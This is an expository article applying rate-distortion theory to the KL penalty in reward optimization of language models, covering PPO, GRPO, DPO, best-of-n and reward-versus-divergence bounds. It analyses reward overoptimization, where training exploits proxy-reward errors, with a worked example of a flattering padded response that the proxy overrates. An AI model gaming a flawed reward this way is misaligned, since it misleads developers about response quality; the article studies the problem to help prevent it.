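# Choosing how far to push a language model from its base distribution: rate-distortion theory and reward overoptimization

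## How a reward moves a model away from its base distribution

Reward optimization is usually a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, score its responses with a number called a reward, and change the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. If training moves the first model far enough to exploit errors in these predictions, its score keeps rising while its responses get worse, which is called overoptimization. Developers therefore limit how far the model may move from its starting point, most often with a distance penalty whose size they must choose. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, describes the best possible tradeoff between reward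 gained and distance moved.

### The base model and the two rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set the problem up this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and later work has kept this setup. The base model, written π0, is this distribution before reward optimization. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations.

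The reward model is trained on comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) assumes that each response has a hidden score and that people prefer the first response with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. The reward model is trained to assign the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

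The resulting score is the proxy reward, r̂. The true reward, r, represents what the developers really want, and nobody observes it outside of experiments. The proxy error for a given response is r̂ − r. Some of this error comes from having too few comparisons, and some comes from the people who make them. On four-way choices, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers on sentiment 38% of the time. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* adds that preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), in which case no single score fits them.

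Labelers can also consistently prefer the wrong thing. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the model trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model that predicted those labelers perfectly would still have been a poor measure of summary quality.

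### Measuring the move in nats

The usual measure of distance from the base model π0 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K. For a new model π, it is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over responses y drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

A prompt with three possible responses is enough to see how it behaves. Say that A is wrong, B is correct and brief, and C is padded and flattering. The base model produces them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the proxy reward scores them 0, 1 and 2. Optimization shifts the probabilities to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Then

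K = ¼ ln(½) + ¼ ln(1) + ½ ln(2) = −0.173 + 0 + 0.347 ≈ 0.173 nats.

Response A contributes a negative term to the KL divergence because it has become less likely, though the total cannot be negative. The average proxy reward rises from 0.75 to 1.25. Moving all the probability to C raises the reward to 2 and the divergence to ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The first half point of reward therefore adds 0.17 nats of divergence, and the remaining three quarters of a point add another 1.21.

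The distance is averaged over the new model's responses. If it were averaged over the base model's responses instead, the model that always answers C would be infinitely far away, since it gives A and B no probability. Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that averaging over the new model's responses heavily penalizes text that is improbable under the base model. This distance is also easy to estimate by sampling responses from the new model, computing their log-probabilities under both models, and averaging the difference.

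Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories cheerfully for 24 tokens and let it move 10 nats from the base model, or about 0.4 nats per token. A typical continuation from the new model is about e^10, or 22,000, times as probable under that model as under the base model.

### A price or a cap

Developers can limit the move by adding a penalty for it. They maximize average r̂ − λK, where λ is the penalty in reward per nat. In the three-response example, the base model scores 0.75, the partial shift scores 1.25 − 0.173λ, and the full move to C scores 2 − 1.386λ. Among those three distributions, the full move scores highest when λ is below about 0.62, the partial shift scores highest from there up to about 2.9, and the base model scores highest above that.

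The other way is to maximize average r̂ while keeping K within a budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the problem in this form and ask how the budget should grow with the amount of preference data. For a perfect optimizer, the two forms give the same set of solutions. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target K, 6 nats for one task and 10 for another, and used a controller that raised λ when K was above the target and lowered it when K was below, by at most 2% per step.

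λ converts divergence from the base distribution into units of reward, so its value means little without the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving λ. A λ of 0.05 may therefore be a very different penalty in two papers whose rewards are on different scales.

With λ at zero, the base model drops out of the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the other standard reason for a penalty, which is that optimization without one may exploit the reward model's errors. But *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) points out that because the penalty measures distance from a fixed model, it hinders training when the task calls for different behavior.

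### Three ways of moving a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was the standard algorithm for years. When developers apply PPO to language models, a second network, the value model, predicts the reward, and each response counts as good or bad relative to that prediction. PPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has changed by about 20% in the favorable direction, changing it further brings no benefit in that round. Because the clip compares the model with its own recent version, many small updates can still move it far from π0. A separate term keeps the model near π0 by subtracting λ times the log-ratio from the reward at each token.

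Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value model. It samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in that work), subtracts the group's average reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty goes directly into the training loss, with a coefficient of 0.04. Because the rewards have already been rescaled, this coefficient weighs KL against standard deviations of reward, and the equivalent amount of raw reward differs from question to question. In the iterative version, the current model replaces the reference model at the start of each round, so the penalty measures distance from the latest checkpoint and does not limit the total distance from the original base model.

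Direct preference optimization (DPO) requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the tilted distribution, which reweights each base probability by exp(reward/λ). Solving that formula for the reward gives λ log(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in a Bradley–Terry comparison, so π can be trained with an ordinary classification loss that adjusts its log-ratios, times λ, to predict which response people chose. These scaled log-ratios serve as the proxy reward. The method works best when the comparison pairs came from the base model. When they did not, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a reference model on the preferred responses.

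Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses without changing the model's weights. It draws n responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. In the three-response example, best-of-2 returns A, B and C with probabilities 4/16, 5/16 and 7/16, at a divergence of 0.14 nats. Many papers compute the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, which would give 0.19 here. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when each response is very improbable and n is not too large, which is common for long text.

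The improvement per nat of KL divergence differs between these methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and this drift still counts toward K.

### What the penalty strength controls

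Lowering λ changes how much reward the model gains, how much variety its responses lose, and how often it gives responses that the proxy overrates. To see all three in the example, suppose the true rewards of A and B match their proxy scores of 0 and 1, while the flattering response C has a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy score of 2. Entropy, the average of −log π(y), measures variety and is zero when the model always gives the same response.

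| | Base model | Partial shift | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Average proxy error | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Average true reward | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 |

A developer who watched only the proxy reward would set λ to zero, because that reward rises across the whole row however bad the proxy is. A developer who minimized only proxy error would never leave the base model, and proxy error can't be observed outside experiments anyway. Entropy can't distinguish the first two columns, because the partial shift moves the distribution without narrowing it. The true reward is highest in the middle column, but it is an average over single responses, so a model that gave one excellent answer every time would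 get full marks despite having no variety. Choosing λ means deciding how much of one quantity to give up for another when one of them can't be observed.

In practice, developers train several models at different penalty strengths and compare the results, according to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). This is expensive for large models, so a theory for choosing the strength would be useful.

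### Why compression has the same trade-off

A photograph compressed into a small file loses detail, and the fewer bits the file has, the larger the error. For each level of error, the rate-distortion function gives the smallest number of bits that any compression method can use.

Best-of-n illustrates the connection. Suppose a sender and a receiver hold the same 16 drafts, all drawn from the base model, but only the sender can see the rewards. The sender needs a message of 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, to identify the best draft. With only one draft, the sender sends nothing and the receiver gets an average response. With more drafts, the message gets longer and the chosen draft gets closer to the best possible reward. Message length corresponds to file size, and the shortfall in reward corresponds to error. The KL divergence of best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats, somewhat less than the length of the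 message. Reinforcement learning and DPO involve no message, but K still measures roughly how much selection it would take to turn the base model's samples into the new model's.

The analogy with compression is imperfect in two ways. The designer of a compression scheme can choose the default distribution to suit the material, whereas here the base model is fixed. Compression theory also assumes that the measure of error is correct. An image format designed around a faulty measure of picture quality would use bits to sharpen the wrong details, and optimizing against a proxy reward carries the same risk.

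### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have derived some results about λ exactly. For example, Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on the true reward attainable with a given budget and number of comparisons, assuming that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. How far this result applies in practice depends on how well that assumption fits real rewards.

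Controlled experiments use a stand-in for the true reward, which is otherwise unavailable. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and could then measure the larger model's "gold" score at every divergence from the base distribution. A limitation of this method is that a network may be easier to imitate than people are.

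Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the training recipes for the recent models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty toward a reference model. This is evidence from full-scale training, but we can't tell from a recipe what a different λ would have done. Many current recipes also take their reward from a program that checks answers, which is much harder to overoptimize than a learned reward model.

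## Deriving the trade-off between reward and divergence

The three-response example compared only three of the possible distributions over A, B and C. Exactly one of all the possible distributions maximizes average reward minus λK, and it has a simple formula. Claude Shannon's 1959 theory of lossy compression leads to the same formula. The derivation works for any reward function, accurate or not, but for now suppose that the scores 0, 1 and 2 are the true rewards r.

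### Shannon's problem

Lossy compression starts with a source, which produces symbols x with known probabilities p(x). A symbol might be a pixel or a coin flip. Decompressing the file yields a reproduction y in place of x, and a distortion function d(x, y) measures how bad that substitution is. The scheme may involve chance, so p(y|x) is the probability that x comes back as y. The rate is the mutual information between the two,

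I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x)/p(y)],

where p(y) is how often y comes out overall. The inner sum is a KL divergence. It measures how far the reproductions of one particular x differ from the reproductions of all symbols together, and the rate is the average of that difference over the source.

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate at which the average distortion stays at or below D. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) also defines its inverse, the distortion-rate function, which gives the least distortion possible at a given rate. The distortion-rate function corresponds to the reward–KL frontier, which gives the greatest average reward attainable at each K.

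A million fair coin flips can be stored in fewer than a million bits if 10% of them may come back wrong. One scheme stores 800,000 flips, or 0.8 bits per flip, and guesses the rest, getting half of the guesses wrong. The best possible scheme needs only 0.53 bits per flip, because R(D) for a fair coin is 1 − h(D) bits, where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Allowing the first 10% of errors saves 0.47 bits per flip, and allowing another 10% saves 0.25 more.

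A designer can add a penalty of λ per nat of rate instead of capping the distortion, and minimize E[d] + λI(X;Y). This is the Lagrangian form of the problem. It is equivalent to maximizing E[−d] − λI(X;Y), which has the same form as E[r] − λK.

| Lossy compression | Reward optimization |
|---|---|
| Source symbol x | What the user wants, which determines the reward |
| Reproduction y | Response y |
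| Distortion d(x, y) | Minus the reward, −r(y) |
| Overall distribution of reproductions, p(y) | Base model, π0 |
| Rate, I(X;Y) | KL divergence, K |
| Price of a nat in distortion | Penalty strength, λ |

The weakest match is between p(y), which the designer can choose, and π0, which is fixed. A fixed π0 also makes the mathematics simpler.

### The exact optimum for a fixed base model

Fix a prompt and a value of λ, and suppose that π is already the best distribution. Moving a sliver of probability from one response to another then can't improve the objective. Adding a little probability to response y changes E[r] − λK at the rate

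r(y) − λ log[π(y)/π0(y)] − λ,

so this quantity must be the same for every response. The final −λ is the same for all of them anyway, which leaves

r(y) − λ log[π(y)/π0(y)] = c for every y.

Solving for π gives π(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) exp(−c/λ). The probabilities must add up to one, so c = λ log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over the base model's responses. The result is the tilted distribution,

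πλ(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

and the constant c is the free energy,

F(λ) = λ log Eπ0[exp(r/λ)].

Every response that the base model can produce keeps a positive probability at the optimum, because the log term makes the marginal gain in the objective from raising a response's probability grow without bound as that probability approaches zero.

If λ is 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) in the three-response example, exp(r/λ) equals 2^r, so each point of reward doubles a response's weight. The base probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 become weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2, gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These match the partial shift in the earlier example, so that shift is the exact optimum for this value of λ. The free energy is λ ln Z = (1/ln 2) × ln 2 = 1. Each response's reward minus its own penalty also equals 1: A has 0 + 1, B has 1 − 0, and C has 2 − 1.

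The balance condition alone doesn't prove that this is a maximum. To prove it, substitute r(y) = λ log[πλ(y)/π0(y)] + F(λ) into the objective. For any distribution π,

Eπ[r] − λ KL(π‖π0) = F(λ) − λ KL(π‖πλ).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique maximizer, and F(λ) is the best attainable value. Every other model falls short of F(λ) by λ times its divergence from the tilted distribution. For example, a model that always answers C scores 2 − 1.44 × 1.39 = 0. Its divergence from the tilted distribution is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it falls short by 1.44 × 0.69 = 1.

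Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the formula follows from the objective, not from a particular algorithm. PPO, GRPO and DPO have the same optimum when they use the same reward, base model and penalty, although they may not get equally close to it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that best-of-n also approaches the tilted distribution, in the sense that the divergence per token between the two goes to zero as responses get longer and n grows exponentially with their length.

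Training never reaches the optimum exactly, so it matters how well the formula describes a model that is only nearly optimal. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model within the same KL budget whose average reward is within ε of the best possible has a divergence of at most ε/λ from the tilted distribution. A shortfall of 0.1 points therefore limits the divergence to 0.1 nats when λ = 1, but allows up to 10 nats when λ = 0.01, which is enough for a very different model. The formula is thus more reliable when the penalty is strong.

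*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the exact result holds for a training run that stops when K reaches a threshold instead of using an explicit penalty. Such a run can end at the right K and still lie below the frontier.

### What one more nat buys

As λ falls, the tilted distribution moves from the base model toward the response with the highest reward.

| λ | Probabilities of A, B, C | K (nats) | Average reward | Free energy |
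|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.44 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.17 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.72 | 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | 0.56 | 1.64 | 1.23 |
| 0.36 | 0.01, 0.06, 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.93 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A few derivatives describe the whole path. They are simplest in terms of b = 1/λ, which measures how hard the reward pulls. Differentiating log Z with respect to b gives the average reward under the tilted distribution, because each exp(br) brings down a factor of r. Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution, so

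dE[r]/db = Var(r).

The log-ratio of the tilted distribution to the base is br − log Z, and its average is K = bE[r] − log Z. Differentiating this by the product rule produces E[r] + b·Var(r) − E[r], and therefore

dK/db = b·Var(r).

Dividing the first result by the second, the variance cancels:

dE[r]/dK = 1/b = λ.

The slope of the frontier at any point equals the penalty strength λ that produces that point. If the possible responses differ in reward, K grows as λ falls, so the slope decreases as K increases and the frontier is concave. Concavity also follows without calculus, because choosing between two models with equal probability gives an average reward halfway between theirs and a KL divergence at most halfway between theirs. The frontier therefore can't fall below the straight line between any two of its points.

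The free energy has an equally simple derivative. Since F = E[r] − λK, and a small move along the frontier changes E[r] by exactly λ times the change in K, those two changes cancel and leave

dF/dλ = −K.

If λ rises by 0.1 from 1.44, F falls by 0.016, close to 0.1 × 0.17. A developer can use this relation before any training, because estimating F requires only rewards for samples from the base model, and the slope of F gives the K that the optimal model would have. When λ is small, a few rare high-reward responses dominate the average of exp(r/λ), so the estimate needs many samples.

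The slope gives a stopping rule. A developer who requires at least 0.72 points of reward for each extra nat of divergence should keep going while reward rises faster than that and stop when it rises more slowly. In the table, reward rises by 2.9 points per nat over the first 0.17 nats, by about 1.0 per nat from 0.17 to 0.56 nats, and by only 0.53 per nat from 0.56 to 1.12 nats. The developer should therefore stop at 0.56 nats, the row for λ = 0.72.

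A cap on K leads to the same distributions. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, note that the capped problem is convex and that the base model's K is below any positive cap. By a standard duality theorem, varying λ then recovers the maximum reward at every cap. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, describe the path traced by varying λ as an anytime process, which can stop at any moment with the best result for the resources spent so far.

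The rule doesn't determine λ. If r were correct and counted everything that developers want, including variety, divergence would do no harm and the right λ would be zero. A positive λ has to reflect something that r leaves out or gets wrong.

### Rewards with a bell-shaped distribution

The log-ratio br − log Z depends on a response only through its reward, so the frontier depends only on the distribution of rewards under the base model. The simplest case is a Gaussian reward distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

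For a Gaussian reward, log Z = μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²). Multiplying the bell curve by exp(r/λ) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean shifted up by σ²/λ. The gain over the base model and the divergence are therefore

gain = σ²/λ and K = σ²/(2λ²),

and eliminating λ gives

gain = σ√(2K).

| K (nats) | Penalty strength λ | Gain in average reward | Base responses that beat the new average |
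|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | σ | σ | 16% |
| 2 | σ/2 | 2σ | 2.3% |
| 8 | σ/4 | 4σ | 0.003% |

Quadrupling the allowed divergence doubles the gain in reward. The first half nat raises reward by one standard deviation, but at 8 nats, one more nat adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

K depends only on the ratio σ/λ. The penalty λ that produces a planned divergence of K nats is σ/√(2K), or about 0.22σ for 10 nats.

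The same ratio determines how much divergence each prompt gets under a single λ. With λ = 1, a prompt whose responses have a reward standard deviation of 2 gets 2 nats, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 0.125 nats. The slope is the same for both prompts, so shifting divergence from one to the other would gain no reward. But the average K can be modest even when the model moves far from its base distribution on prompts where the reward varies a lot.

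The square-root curve resembles what happens in training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward rises roughly in proportion to √K throughout RLHF, and say that their own theory doesn't yet explain it. A Gaussian reward would explain it, but the finding is weak evidence that the reward is Gaussian, because any reward with a finite variance σ² and not-too-heavy tails has a frontier that starts out close to σ√(2K). In the three-response example σ is 0.83, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.49 at 0.17 nats, and the true gain is 0.50. At 1.39 nats it predicts 1.38, but the best response is only 1.25 points above the base average. The Gaussian curve also fails at larger divergences for other rewards with a ceiling or unusual tails.

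### When the reference is free to change

In Shannon's problem, p(y) isn't given in advance. The designer wants the default distribution that makes the average rate as low as possible, and the best choice is the overall distribution of the reproductions themselves. That leads to a circular problem, since the best reproductions depend on the default and the best default depends on the reproductions. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves it by alternating between the two. With u(x, y) for the reward of response y in situation x, it works as follows:

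1. Start with any default q(y) that gives every response some probability.
2. For each situation x, tilt the default: p(y|x) = q(y) exp(u(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).
3. Replace the default with the average of the tilted distributions: q(y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing.

Step 2 is the tilted distribution again. Step 3 has no equivalent in ordinary reward optimization with a fixed base model. Gottwald and Braun (2018) explain in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* that the alternation works because the objective is jointly convex in the two distributions. But computing Z(x) requires scoring every possible response, which is easy for four actions and infeasible for all the texts a language model can write.

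*Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) includes a small problem that shows how much the freedom to change q matters. A decision-maker faces two equally likely tasks. One action earns 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, a second action does the reverse, a compromise earns 0.7 on both, and a fourth action earns nothing. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm's default is an even split between the two specialist actions, and the decision-maker always picks the right one. At λ = 1, it always takes the compromise, regardless of the task. The switch happens near λ = 0.55, where the free energy with the even split as default, λ log(½e^(1/λ) + ½), falls below the compromise's 0.7 as λ rises.

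Now suppose the default is fixed and gives the compromise 98% of the time and each specialist 1% of the time. At λ = 0.3, the optimal decision-maker with this default chooses the compromise in 97% of cases, whereas with the optimized default it would choose the right specialist in 97% of cases. Always choosing the right specialist would require a divergence of 4.6 nats from the fixed default, but only 0.69 from the optimized one. Reliably producing behavior that is rare under a fixed base model therefore requires a large divergence, even when that behavior is simple to describe.

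With only one task, optimizing the default makes the problem trivial. Each round tilts the distribution toward the highest reward and makes the result the new default, until the default always gives the best response and the rate is zero. Likewise, a source that always emits the same picture needs no bits. The KL penalty for a single reward function therefore constrains the policy only because π0 is fixed. DeepSeekMath's iterative version of GRPO partly removes this constraint by resetting the reference to the current model in each round.

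### When K is a rate

Users who send the same prompt may want different things. Write θ for what a particular user wants, πθ for the model's distribution of responses when it knows θ, and π̄ for the average of these distributions over users. The log-ratio splits into two parts, log(πθ/π0) = log(πθ/π̄) + log(π̄/π0), and averaging over responses and users gives

average KL(πθ‖π0) = I(θ; response given prompt) + KL(π̄‖π0).

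The first term is a rate in Shannon's sense, the information that responses carry about what users want. The second term measures the shift common to all users, which is how far the average of the tuned distributions is from the base model. K is a pure rate only when the base model equals that average, making the second term zero.

For example, suppose half of the users want the brief response B, half want the longer response C, and the model gives each user the one they want. The response distribution for each user is then ln 4, or 1.39 nats, from the base. The responses carry ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the user. The other 0.69 nats come from no longer giving anyone the wrong answer A. Ordinary RLHF uses one reward function for everyone, so θ doesn't vary, the information term is zero, and all of K comes from moving the average distribution away from the base.

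K has an exact meaning in compression theory, where engineers sometimes have to compress data with a codebook (the list of allowed reproductions) that came from the wrong distribution. Dembo and Kontoyiannis (2002), in *Source Coding, Large Deviations, and Approximate Pattern Matching*, analyze this case for a source P, a fixed codebook distribution Q and a distortion limit D. They define the required rate R₁(P, Q, D) as the smallest KL divergence from P × Q, which draws the source symbol and the codeword independently, to a joint distribution that keeps the source P and meets the limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Stochastic Lossy Coding of Markov Sources* (2022) writes the rate for a mismatched codebook as a mutual information plus a KL divergence, the same two terms as above.

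When the source is constant, which corresponds to a single reward function, R₁ reduces to the smallest K at which the average reward reaches a given target. This is the reward–KL frontier with its axes swapped. Dembo and Kontoyiannis's theorem also implies that if the base model writes n independent responses, the probability that their average reward reaches the target shrinks like e^(−nK) for this K. In the three-response example, an average reward of 1.25 requires 0.173 nats, so for large n this probability roughly halves with every four responses added.

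### From bounded rationality to language models

The formula came to language models from research on decision-makers with limited resources. Economists' standard model of choice assumes that people find the best option however long the search takes. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun added the effort of searching to the model, first in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) and then more fully in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). They required the effort of narrowing down to an event to depend only on its probability p, to add up over successive steps, and to be greater for rarer events. Only a multiple of −log p satisfies all three requirements. Similarly, in physics, compressing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p, and λ corresponds to the temperature.

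Ortega and Braun model a decision-maker that departs from its default behavior to maximize expected utility minus λ times the KL divergence from that default. They interpret the free energy as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff worth as much as the uncertain choice after subtracting the penalty for search. In the three-response example, the certainty equivalent is 1 at λ = 1.44. It rises to the best response's reward of 2 as λ approaches zero, and falls to the base model's average of 0.75 as λ grows without bound. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) later gathered these results into one framework, and *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) also interpreted the penalty in terms of an opponent.

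The search behind the penalty can be literal repeated sampling. In *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) sample from the tilted distribution by drawing a response from the default, accepting it with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ), and trying again if it is rejected. In the three-response example at λ = 1.44, the acceptance probabilities for A, B and C are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so a sample takes two draws on average. For a divergence of K nats, a sample takes at least e^K draws on average, which is about 7 for 2 nats and 3,000 for 8 nats. This argument no longer justifies the penalty for a trained language model, because the search happens during training and the finished model generates each response without repeated draws, however far it has moved from the base.

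Genewein and Braun made the link to rate-distortion theory explicit by letting the default vary, as in the two-task problem above. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani had already extended the idea to sequences of actions. They weighed a decision-maker's expected future reward against the information it will need for future decisions, and compared this trade-off to the one in compression.

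Arumugam and colleagues find that rate-distortion theory fits sequential decisions imperfectly, because the value of an action depends on what the decision-maker will do later, and its behavior can change which situations it encounters. The distortion and the source therefore both shift during optimization. A language model that writes one response to a given prompt avoids both problems, since the reward of a finished response is fixed and the prompt came from someone else. Both problems return for an agent that works over many turns, because its earlier actions determine later prompts.

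Korbak and colleagues gave the formula a Bayesian interpretation, in which the base model is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty is then variational inference, the standard way to fit a model to a posterior that is too complicated to compute directly. Their main argument is that without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring text, even when the reward is perfect. They also cite methods that perform about as well without reinforcement learning, by minimizing a divergence from a target distribution. From this they conclude that the divergence, more than the reward maximization, accounts for the success of RLHF.

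The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty better than its size. In the three-response example, the evidence favors C over A by 4 to 1 at λ = 1.44. Halving λ raises the ratio to 16 to 1, as if the same evidence were counted twice. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data and a model of how they arose determine the strength of the evidence. Here the developer sets that strength by choosing λ, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

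Repeated evidence also suggests a way to train. Tilting twice with b = 0.1 has the same effect as tilting once with b = 0.2, so a series of easy steps can replace a hard one. Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* proposes sampling from a slightly tilted model by rejection, fine-tuning the model on the accepted texts, and repeating until every text in a batch passes the acceptance test for the final λ. This stopping rule is too strict, because in the three-response example, a batch of ten drawn from the intended distribution at λ = 1.44 would pass only about 2% of the time, and training would usually continue well past the target. Counting rounds is more accurate, because the total b after t exact rounds is t times the b of a single round.

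## Theory of reward: how much a given divergence can buy

The square-root curve for a Gaussian reward, σ√(2K), reaches 4 standard deviations at 8 nats. At that divergence, one of the other rewards below allows a gain of only 3, and another more than 10. The possible gain depends on how often the base model already writes high-scoring responses. As before, r is the true reward, so a higher score always means a better response.

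### A limit for every algorithm

Every model π falls short of the free energy F(λ) by λ times its divergence from the tilted distribution, so Eπ[r] − λK can't exceed F(λ). Subtracting the base model's average reward μ from both sides and moving λK to the right gives the entropy inequality,

gain ≤ λK + λ log Eπ0[exp((r − μ)/λ)].

It holds for every positive λ, even one that had no part in training π.

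A sub-Gaussian reward is, roughly, one whose extreme scores are no more common than those of a bell curve. The exact condition is that log Eπ0[exp((r − μ)/λ)] is at most σ²/(2λ²) for every λ. A Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. Substituting it into the inequality gives

gain ≤ λK + σ²/(2λ).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = σ/√(2K), where both terms equal σ√(K/2), and therefore

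gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved this bound and pointed out that no algorithm can beat it, because the proof uses nothing about π except its divergence K. For a given reward, the only way to raise the limit is to start from a base model that writes very high-scoring responses more often.

A model can also fall below the limit by using divergence on changes that don't raise its average reward. Suppose the base model's reward is Gaussian with σ = 1, and training halves the standard deviation as well as raising the average. The narrowing alone uses 0.32 nats, so at a total of 2 nats the average rises by 1.83 instead of 2. Mroueh proves a second bound that can account for this loss, using the tuned model's σ and the divergence averaged over base responses instead of tuned ones. In this example it limits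 the gain to 1.94.

### Pass/fail rewards

When a program marks each response right or wrong, the reward is 1 or 0. The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so correct responses keep their probabilities relative to one another. Raising the success rate from p to q therefore costs

K = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If the base model succeeds 10% of the time, the costs are as follows.

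| Success rate | K (nats) | Penalty strength λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | ∞ |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 2.22 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 0 |

The penalty in the last column is 1 divided by the increase in the log-odds of success, log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests using this relation to choose a target success rate instead of λ, because a success rate is easier to interpret.

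Always answering correctly requires a divergence of at least log(1/p), which here is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The distribution that achieves this minimum discards all wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that no other distribution that is always correct is as close to the base model. Beyond this point, more divergence only moves probability from some correct responses to others. For example, a model that always gives one correct response with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 is 6.9 nats from the base and earns no more reward.

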